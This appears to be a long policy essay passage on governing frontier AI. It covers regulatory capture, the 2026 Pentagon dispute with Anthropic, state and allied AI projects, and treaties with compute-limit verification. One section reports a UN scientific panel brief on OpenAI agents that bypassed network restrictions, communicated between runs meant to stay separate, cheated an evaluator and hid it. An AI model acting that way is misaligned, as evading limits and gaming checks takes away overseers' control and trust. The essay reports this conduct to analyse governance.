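Some people accuse AI companies of the opposite kind of capture, seeking strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Anthropic's call for mandatory testing would attract this accusation. Earle reports that some members of Congress have since made that accusation, and quotes the former diplomat James Lewis saying regulation benefits a company "because it hinders your competitors".

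Annual audits and tests before release have high fixed costs, so they would burden small developers most. Whether a threshold would exempt those developers, as is usually argued, depends on what it measures. Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would then take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $21 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A well-funded start-up could pay that, so the EU's compute threshold could apply to a company with almost no revenue. California's heaviest duties and Anthropic's proposed law would not apply to such a company, because both also depend on the developer's finances.

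A threshold can still discourage growth. The Institute for Security and Technology compares audits and tests to a "tollbooth" that a start-up meets as it reaches the frontier. If audits and tests cost $10 million a year, a company that had just reached $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of its revenue on them, while Anthropic would spend about 0.015%. Government could reduce this gap by charging large developers more and paying for small developers' first tests.

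Thresholds don't help large developers that publish their models' weights. Anthropic wants government to be able to reverse a dangerous release, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A rule giving government this power would hurt Meta, Mistral and Chinese developers more than Anthropic, which keeps its weights private. The rule could still be justified, even though it would help Anthropic, because published and private weights differ in risk.

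The companies' behaviour gives only limited support to the charge that strict rules mainly protect the leaders. If they did, OpenAI's president would have little reason to fund a network that wants light rules. Anthropic has spent its own money backing stricter rules, but its plan exempts most start-ups and would let government block Anthropic's best model. Its support for tighter chip controls fits the charge better, since those controls hold back Chinese competitors and do Anthropic little harm.

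### Whether company rules need public authorisation

Even without lobbying, AI companies would make rules for the public by deciding what their models will refuse, recommend or conceal. Abiri argues that people accept such power as rightful only if it comes from an institution they recognise, gives reasons they understand and lets them challenge its decisions. A company can give reasons and hear appeals, but it can't make itself an institution that people recognise.

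Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, adds that company leaders help create their own authority. Barkett compared essays Altman and Amodei published in 2024 and found that both men presented advanced AI as inevitable and implied that their own companies were indispensable to it. Comparing the essays can't show whether they persuaded readers.

Abiri wants recognised public institutions to set limits on AI companies' most important rules. The companies would publish those rules with a record of every change, and an impartial reviewer could correct both a bad decision and the rule behind it.

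The strongest objection to requiring government approval of a chatbot's rules is that it would give governments power over speech. Newspapers also decide what the public reads, and democracies deliberately don't license them. A government with this power could make a chatbot praise the president or refuse to discuss a scandal. It could also remove limits that protect citizens, such as Anthropic's ban on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance.

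This objection is convincing for rules about opinions, but much less so for rules about dangerous help. Such help can harm people who never used the model, and governments already regulate products that endanger bystanders. Legislators could therefore set binding limits on it and leave political and cultural questions to the companies. Some rules, such as those on political persuasion, would fall between these two categories, and courts would have to settle disputes about them.

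Public approval also means little if officials can't judge what they are approving. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a government that merely ratifies companies' proposals does not meet the spirit of a democratic process. Legislators need enough expertise of their own to reject a company's draft and write a different one.

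## Government ownership and direction of AI projects

Laws and export controls leave AI models privately owned. A government can go further by paying for AI development, directing it, or owning the developer.

### Five ways for a state to take part

The mildest form of government involvement is to buy computers and lend them to researchers, as the United States, Britain and the EU already do. This helps universities study AI but gives a government no control over what companies build. Stronger forms differ in who controls the model and who pays for it.

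| Form | Who owns the model? | Who could stop a training run? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing for researchers | Usually the researchers or their universities | The body that runs the computer | Taxpayers |
| Public laboratory | One state, or several together | The laboratory's governing council | Taxpayers |
| Public-private partnership | Whoever the contract names | Usually the lead government | Governments and companies |
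| Compulsory order to a company | The company | The company, unless the order covers training | The government pays for what it buys, and the company bears the cost of complying |
| Full nationalisation | The state | The state | Taxpayers, who must also compensate shareholders |

Nationalising the leading developers would be expensive because the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Buying Anthropic and OpenAI alone would cost about $2.75 trillion at Anthropic's listing price and OpenAI's target valuation. A president would probably also need Congress's approval, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills without it, even during the Korean War.

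In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a paper on public institutions for frontier AI, Belfield (2024) considers nationalisation very unlikely for these reasons and because the US government has had little experience of it for decades. The government did take about 61% of General Motors in 2009, and sold its last shares four years later at a loss of roughly $11 billion, but the company was bankrupt and needed a rescue. An AI developer that could no longer pay for its compute would also be much cheaper to take over than a healthy one.

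Governments can also gain influence over a company without buying all of it. In 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It also obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. US Steel accepted this to win approval for its sale to a Japanese company. With a golden share in an AI developer, a government could veto training runs, and so hold one of an owner's most important powers at little cost. The developer would need a reason to agree, such as a loan guarantee.

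### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The 2026 dispute over military use of Claude is the best test so far of what a government can compel an AI company to do without owning it. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

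The department objected to a supplier having a veto over military decisions. Thayer (2026) defends this position for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that commanders face uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful uses. However, the two bans were only contract terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and could not alter a model or shut it down after supplying it.

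On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as an essential supplier. Anthropic refused, and the government took several measures at once.

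| Measure | Intended effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Make Anthropic supply Claude without the two bans | Hegseth threatened this but chose other measures |
| President Trump's ban | Stop every federal agency using Anthropic's products | A federal judge blocked it in August |
| Hegseth's boycott order | Stop military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | The same judge blocked it |
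| Designation under a procurement law known as section 3252 | Keep Anthropic out of contracts for national security systems | The same judge struck it down |
| Designation under a 2018 supply-chain law | Remove Claude from the department's systems and its contractors' work on them | An appeals court upheld it in September |

The two courts disagreed partly because the laws define risk differently. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government's whole case rested on a four-page memo that Emil Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it.

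The 2018 law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that two of the three appeals judges in Washington read this to include a supplier with good intentions. They reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. The third judge, Karen Henderson, warned that any company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the department's terms and risking the label.

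On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The designation remains in effect. In April the court refused to suspend it, describing the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained" financial risk during a military conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

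The government stopped buying Claude for the military but did not get Claude on the terms it wanted. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), yet its revenue grew twelvefold in a year. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department got two Anthropic models withdrawn within hours. So far, American officials have found it easier to stop a company from supplying a model than to make it supply one, and neither episode gave them control over training.

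The Defense Production Act might have changed this. Belfield describes it as mainly a power to make companies fill government orders first. A court might not let officials use it to rewrite a supplier's terms. The government could reply that it wanted the same model, with two clauses removed from the contract. But if Claude itself refused some tasks, Anthropic would have to retrain it.

### An allied partnership with first call on chips

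Belfield's own proposal is a partnership between the US government, its allies and the main Western AI companies. The allies would include Britain, some EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The plan has five phases:

1. The governments agree on a pilot project and commit to buying the next generation of AI chips before chipmakers produce it.
2. The partnership builds a data centre and trains a frontier model, with risk assessments and tests throughout. Member countries use the model over the internet, or licensed bodies in each country receive its weights.
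3. If the pilot succeeds, the partners repeat the process with each new generation of chips, roughly every one to two years.
4. Chipmakers sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else for a set period. Private developers can join or build smaller models. They can buy the chips once the partnership has finished with them.
5. The partnership shares some information with rivals such as China, to reassure them that it has no secret training runs.

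The fourth phase would give governments control over frontier training without a ban, because a developer without the newest chips could not keep up. It would also be the hardest phase to carry out now. Anthropic alone has about $900 billion of spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure, and its suppliers have borrowed against such contracts.

Belfield considers giving each country a vote but expects the United States to make the final decisions and consult the others. The data centres would be on American soil, with American agencies in charge of security. Allies could object or leave. A threat to leave would be serious from the Netherlands or Taiwan, which have the key companies in the chip supply chain, but much weaker from most others. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also rely on American military protection.

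Belfield ranks a private project, a national one and an allied one on seven criteria. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are judgments, and the low feasibility ranking matters most because the allied project's benefits depend on it getting started. The Trump administration's threats of tariffs and chip restrictions against allies make such a partnership less likely than it was in 2024.

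### A CERN for AI

People often call such projects a "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. European governments founded CERN in 1954 because the most powerful accelerators were becoming too expensive for most countries to build alone. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. Members of an AI laboratory organized the same way would own its models jointly, and their council could stop a training run.

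CERN's founding treaty bars military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. A frontier AI laboratory could not safely adopt the publication requirement, because publishing a model's weights would let anyone remove its safeguards. CERN has also brought together scientists from rival states, but Belfield thinks the risk of espionage rules out including China in a frontier AI project.

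The comparison works better for a laboratory that studies AI safety. Such a laboratory could publish most of its findings and work with scientists from rival countries. It would need far less compute than a frontier developer but would depend on companies to let it study their best models.

Money is the main problem for a European frontier laboratory. Belfield cites a 2024 report that the European Commission was considering a CERN-inspired plan to spend about €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. That is $16 billion to $23 billion a year, about as much as Anthropic was spending on compute to develop future models in early 2026. It might support one serious developer, at least at 2026 prices, but it is far below the €800 billion over three years that *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* says a competitive project would need.

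### Europe's AI gigafactories

The EU has made more progress on computing infrastructure than on a joint laboratory. The Commission announced plans for AI gigafactories, large data centres for training advanced models, in February 2025. On July 30, 2026, it opened bidding for up to seven of them, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

Planned public funding for up to seven AI gigafactories in the EU is €10 billion (Associated Press, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026). This includes matching money from member states, and the EU hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*). Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* puts the EU's own share at €5 billion and France's planned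 contribution at €100 million. Only about €1 billion was firmly committed when bidding opened, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026).

The four largest American spenders plan capital expenditure of about $730 billion in 2026, or $2 billion a day.

| Project | Cost | Equivalent in the four companies' spending |
|---|---|---|
| Gigafactories, public money | €10 billion ($11.4 billion) | 6 days |
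| Gigafactories, with hoped-for private money | €30 billion ($34 billion) | 17 days |
| CERN-inspired European fund | €100 billion ($114 billion) over five to seven years | 57 days |
| Allied partnership, using Belfield's comparison with the F-35 fighter | About $400 billion | 200 days |

The $400 billion is only a rough guide, since it is closer to the cost of developing and buying the whole American F-35 fleet than to the initial research cost Belfield describes. Belfield also expected a data centre costing hundreds of billions to strain even the largest companies. These companies now spend that much every year, so the case for governments sharing the cost is weaker than it was in 2024. It would become stronger again if lenders lost confidence.

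The gigafactories would help European researchers and start-ups get compute, but they would not give the EU control over frontier AI. Stan points out that the chips would still be American, so the US government could restrict the supply.

### Security, racing and concentrated power

Protection against theft is a strong argument for public projects. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no AI company met level three, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Only levels four and five are meant to stop capable states. A government project could vet its staff closely and make them work in sealed rooms without their phones, but these rules would slow research and drive some people away, especially if the project excluded foreign citizens.

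A single project would also reduce the pressure on companies to release models before their rivals do. People who want AI to advance more gradually might welcome the slower work. But merging American developers would not end the race with China, and could intensify it if Chinese leaders saw the project as a weapons programme. Belfield argues that including allies would reassure China, because the United States would find it harder to plan a surprise attack in secret. This reassurance is weak if, as Belfield expects, the United States makes the decisions and guards the data centres, because the allies might then know little more than China does.

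The Pentagon dispute shows the danger of concentrated power. Anthropic could refuse the government's terms and challenge its response in court because it was a separate company with its own money. The head of a state laboratory who refused to allow mass surveillance could lose the job, and the public might never hear about it. Public ownership makes AI more accountable only if legislators, courts and whistleblowers can find out what the project is doing. Under private ownership, a few executives can also misuse a powerful model, but several competing companies at least give the public and the government alternatives.

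### The comparison with the Manhattan Project

Some supporters of a national AI project compare it to the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Both depend on huge, scarce industrial facilities, are driven by fear of a rival, and face a serious threat from spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to the Manhattan Project with the British team, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

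The Manhattan Project also relied on private companies more than the comparison usually suggests. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium reactors, which the government owned. Under the same arrangement, a company could run a data centre and train AI models that belong to the state.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails on money and markets. The project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion today. The four largest American spenders on AI now invest that much in less than three weeks. The government was the only customer for atomic bombs, so it did not have to buy out an existing industry, whereas AI companies already have the models, the staff and more than a billion users. Secrecy would also be harder now. Belfield notes that the wartime government hid the project's funding from Congress and even from the vice president, but satellites can photograph a large data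 centre, and Chinese companies publish models only months behind the best American ones.

The Manhattan Project's history should also worry America's allies. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists, but the United States shut them out of decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war. The project was meant to beat Germany to the bomb, yet work continued after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that the German programme was far behind. A government that started an AI project to stay ahead of China might likewise find it hard to stop if the threat proved smaller than feared.

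## International agreements on advanced AI

A government can restrain companies and laboratories in its own territory, but it can do little more than slow a rival country that wants to train a more powerful model. Governments would have to agree on a shared limit, and no agreement in force today limits how powerful a frontier model can be. They have produced many declarations, expert reports and plans for talks, and one binding treaty on AI, which too few of them have ratified.

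### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the European Union, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind (Council of Europe, 2026). Governments that join must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement.

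The convention is stricter about public bodies than about companies. Under the treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024), a government must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, the government must "address risks and impacts", but it can do so by applying the convention's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". A company therefore has duties only if its own government creates them. Norway has chosen to apply the principles to companies, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will rely on its AI Act, so its ratification adds little to what OpenAI or Anthropic must already do there.

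The exclusions matter more for frontier AI. Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover defence. It also leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. The convention might therefore apply to a test in which agents break into another company's systems and reach people's private data.

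Each government that joins the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI chooses its own oversight body and must report on its work within two years. Governments settle disputes by negotiation, and any of them can leave with about three months' notice. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* quotes lawyers at the firm Bird & Bird, who found "no strict enforcement criteria". Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) adds that unclear rules for companies could undermine the whole convention, because companies develop and deploy so much AI.

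The convention is not yet in force, although some websites say it is. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The Dutch government's treaty record, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the other four ratifications must come from members. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until April 1, 2027.

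### What the United Nations has set up

In September 2024 the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that led to two new bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. It reviews evidence about civilian AI but does not prescribe policy. Governments discuss policy in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first full session was due in Geneva in July 2026, with another planned for New York in 2027. The United Nations says the Dialogue is "not a regulatory or enforcement body".

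The main advantage of these bodies is that every country can take part. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the rich countries of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred countries had joined none.

On September 21, 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. According to the brief, the agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The panel's co-chair, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, said that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

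According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel suggested that countries may have to treat AI safety as a shared security problem and not leave it to companies alone. Failures can cross borders, and no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. This is a good reason for governments to share incident reports, which they could do without agreeing to slow AI development. The panel itself made no recommendations and did not estimate the probability of a severe loss of control.

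Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected ordinary corporate liability. They are right that OpenAI chose how to run the tests. But the immediate lesson the panel drew was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. Corporate carelessness and misalignment are also compatible explanations, since a company can be careless with a model that has the wrong goals.

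### From Bletchley to the Manchester Compact

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. They also commissioned a regular scientific review. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026). Several governments set up safety institutes to test models. At the Seoul summit in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

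Governments then lost interest in safety as a theme. The 2025 summit in Paris was about "AI Action", and Chesterman reports that many attendees found it more like a trade show. The United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration, and both renamed their safety institutes. India, the next host, emphasised AI's impact and the sharing of its benefits. The summits have produced useful evidence and some skilled testers, but no limits on any model.

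Britain now wants to bring safety back through the G20, a group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on November 30, 2026. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
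- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The institute has also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

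The G20 is a sensible forum for seeking agreement, because its members include the United States, China and the EU. But it works by consensus, its declarations are not legally binding, and President Trump has rejected binding limits. The guardrails also set aims but no thresholds, so two governments could sign them and still disagree about whether a particular model was acceptable. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is seeking international agreement before it passes its own AI law. Britain might persuade more governments if it could show them the rules working at home.

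### What a binding agreement would need

An agreement that actually restrained frontier AI would need five things:

- a limit that inspectors can measure
- a duty on each state to make its companies obey the limit
- a way to verify that states and companies are complying
- a response to cheating that is strong enough to deter it
- a reason for countries to join and stay

It is difficult to choose what an agreement should limit. Chesterman thinks the most important gap is the lack of "red lines", especially against AI that people could not control or contain. Almost every government could accept such a rule, but nobody can yet test reliably for uncontrollable AI. Training compute is easier to measure but is only a rough guide to danger. A limit on tested capabilities would address the danger more directly, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

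Treaties generally bind governments, but companies train the models, so an agreement has to require states to control their companies. If the United States joined, it would need a domestic law that let officials stop an unauthorised training run, and Congress has not passed one. A formal treaty would also need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A president could sign an executive agreement without that vote, but the next president could more easily abandon it. China's government can direct its companies more easily, so American negotiators would worry less about whether it could enforce a limit than about whether it would do so honestly.

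### A compute limit, from declaration to penalty

Suppose governments agreed that nobody could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP without an international agency's approval. Belfield proposes several measures that could support such a rule. Together they might work as follows:

1. **Declaration.** A developer tells its government about a planned training run and submits evidence that the run is acceptably safe. The government informs the agency.
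2. **Tracking.** Each advanced chip has a unique number in a register, and its owner reports any sale or move.
3. **Monitoring.** Large data centres send auditors anonymised reports on how they use their chips.
4. **Inspection.** Inspectors visit data centres, count the chips, look for tampering and compare what they find with the reports.
5. **Penalty.** The government stops an undeclared run and punishes the company. If it refuses, other countries stop selling it advanced chips.

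Inspectors could concentrate on a few data centres, because most are far too small to break the limit alone. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 25 days at SpaceX's Colossus 2 and almost a year at Huawei's Horinger site.

Random checks can be effective at large sites. Suppose a company secretly used a tenth of Colossus 2 for a forbidden run, which would take about eight months. If inspectors examined 30 chips at random, they would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of picking at least one that was part of the run. But they would need to know what each chip was doing. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to random chips, because a chip busy with something else would reply late. This protects commercial secrets, but it shows only that a chip is busy, not whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions,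 and companies short of compute keep most of their chips busy anyway.

Punishment is the weakest part of enforcing an agreement when a great power breaks it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, reports serious violations to the UN Security Council. A similar agency for AI could not rely on the council to punish the United States or China, because both can veto its decisions. Other countries could cut off supplies, but the United States designs most of the best AI chips and already restricts their sale to China. In practice, the main penalty for either country would be that the other stopped observing the agreed limit.

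### Where detection is weak

A hidden data centre would need about 79,000 H100s to complete the forbidden run in a year. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, it would draw about 110 megawatts. Satellite images would probably reveal a site of that size, and researchers have used them to measure the cooling equipment at Horinger. Ten sites of 11 megawatts each would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary data centres. Training a model across distant sites is technically harder and would take longer, but a government determined to cheat might accept that.

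Before 1991, the IAEA mainly checked the nuclear sites and materials that countries declared. Iraq, which had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, ran a secret nuclear weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the country's defeat in the Gulf War. The agency then gained wider powers, including access to undeclared places and environmental sampling, but only in countries that accept an additional agreement. Uranium enrichment can leave tiny traces that inspectors can find years later. An AI training run leaves no similar trace outside the building, so an AI agency would depend more on tracking chips, checking electricity use and whistleblowers.

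Better algorithms would steadily weaken a fixed compute limit. If the compute needed for the same performance keeps halving every eight months, then two years from now a developer would need only 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP to match a model trained at today's limit. That would take about 10,000 H100s running for a year and 14 megawatts of power. To hold capabilities steady, governments would have to lower the limit just as fast, and each reduction would bring more companies and smaller sites under inspection. AI that speeds up research would require even faster reductions. Nuclear inspectors have a more stable target, the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

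A training limit would also not affect models that anyone can already download, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. People can adapt these with much less compute than the original training took. Companies can also get more from a finished model by running many copies or running each for longer. A limit on training compute might therefore slow the development of the next generation of models without slowing research done by current ones.

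### Three designs for an agreement

Like the IAEA, Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would promote a technology and check that members use it safely. It would grow out of the network of national safety institutes, which would begin by testing models together, then develop common safeguards, monitor whether countries followed them, and finally try out inspections of data centres.

Belfield also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the NPT, most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament from the five recognised nuclear powers. Under the chips agreement, a country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

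Amodei suggests a series of agreements with authoritarian governments, starting with bans on narrow uses, then shared testing, and finally a limit on how fast AI may improve itself.

| | International AI Agency | Secure Chips Agreement | Amodei's ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What countries accept | Common safeguards and outside checks | Chip sales only to certified countries | Bans on some uses, then testing, then a speed limit |
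| Why they might join | Shared research and benefits | Access to advanced chips | Protection from dangers that both sides fear |
| Main weakness | Countries must admit inspectors | Little power over countries that make their own chips | The most important step comes last |

Belfield's strongest argument for using chips is that few companies make what is needed to produce them. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has six to 59 manufacturers. Belfield, writing in 2024, assumed that frontier models would keep needing ever more compute in large data centres. He accepts that his case would be much weaker if better algorithms or training across many sites changed this.

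The Secure Chips Agreement is also in tension with the policy Amodei favours. Belfield would offer chips as a reward for accepting inspections, while Amodei wants tighter controls on chips so that democracies keep their lead. The two policies could be combined if the United States first restricted chips and later offered them in exchange for verified limits. But the longer it waited, the more China would invest in making its own chips, and the less the offer would be worth.

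Amodei's ladder has the advantage of requiring no trust at the start. In November 2024, for example, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But even narrow bans can be hard to achieve. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty, and Chesterman notes that the countries best able to use such weapons have tended to be least willing to accept even non-binding commitments. The speed limit at the top of the ladder would be even harder to achieve, because inspectors would have to follow a company's research as well as count its chips.

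### Where talks between the United States and China stand

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the dialogue will cover both risks and benefits. The two governments also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

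These details came from the White House, and Beijing did not immediately comment on them (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). In its own, more general account of the leaders' talks, China said that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

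An incident channel could still be valuable. If an American company's agents broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese bank, the US government could quickly tell China that it had not ordered the attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. But officials can only pass on what they know, and California gives developers up to 15 days to report most critical incidents, which could be far too slow in a crisis.

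In the September announcements, the two countries agreed to talk and to warn each other, which is near the bottom of Amodei's ladder. The announcements include no limit on training, no inspections and no penalties. Two months later, the United States tightened its restrictions on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Why the ozone and missile treaties worked

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent. It limited ozone-depleting chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and countries have since phased out almost 99% of these chemicals. Chesterman calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history.

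Frontier AI shares some of the conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol phase out CFCs. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and countries that joined the protocol restricted trade with those that didn't, as members of an agreement on AI chips would. But CFC producers could also develop substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and expected to sell their replacements. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on frontier models for most of their business and have no equally profitable product to sell instead. Rich countries also paid poorer ones to switch from CFCs, whereas a country that gave up frontier AI might want compensation for lost military power as well as lost income.

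Missile treaties are a closer precedent for an AI agreement between two rivals who distrust each other. American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos and submarines, and a 1987 treaty on shorter- and intermediate-range missiles added inspections on the ground. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under that treaty. Each had enough other weapons to retaliate, so neither would have gained much by hiding a few missiles. The two sides were also roughly equal, which made it easier to agree on equal limits.

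AI has none of these advantages to the same degree. A model's weights fit on a few storage drives, and a data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a model or serving customers. The United States has seven to nine times as much compute as China, so a freeze could preserve an American lead that China would resent, while equal limits would require the United States to give up more. A country that cheated successfully might also gain much more than it would from a few extra missiles, if one secret breakthrough let an AI system rapidly build its successors.

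The 1987 missile treaty also shows that detecting a violation may not end it. The United States accused Russia of developing a forbidden missile, failed over several years to persuade it to stop, and left the treaty in 2019. Negotiators of an AI agreement would need to decide in advance what happens after inspectors find a violation, because a rival that is months behind cannot wait years for the dispute to be resolved.

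### Whether agreement must wait for a crisis

Some doubt that governments will accept binding limits before a disaster. Chesterman argues that major changes to global institutions require a crisis. The First World War led to the League of Nations, the Second to the United Nations, and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki eventually to the IAEA. Climate change suggests that even a broad scientific consensus may not be enough. Chesterman sees AI as a faster-moving problem, with no consensus and even less willingness to act together.

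The history of the IAEA strengthens this case. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The agency began work only in 1957, 12 years after Hiroshima, and the NPT took effect in 1970. If AI governance took that long after a disaster, rules written for the models that caused it would probably be useless.

The ozone treaties support a more hopeful view. Governments signed a general convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the hole over Antarctica. The convention committed countries to research and further talks, but not to binding cuts. Those talks, along with alarm over the hole, led to the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

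Verification can also begin before an agreement takes effect. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests is still not in force because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Its members still built a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. The network could not stop those tests, but governments now know that they could verify a ban.

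AI has no comparable system, although the company employees who called for pacing in July asked governments to help develop one. Much of the work could start without China. The United States and its allies could number new chips, report large training runs to each other and let each other's inspectors into a few data centres. They could also hide some training runs as a test, to measure how many the inspectors miss before a treaty relies on inspections.
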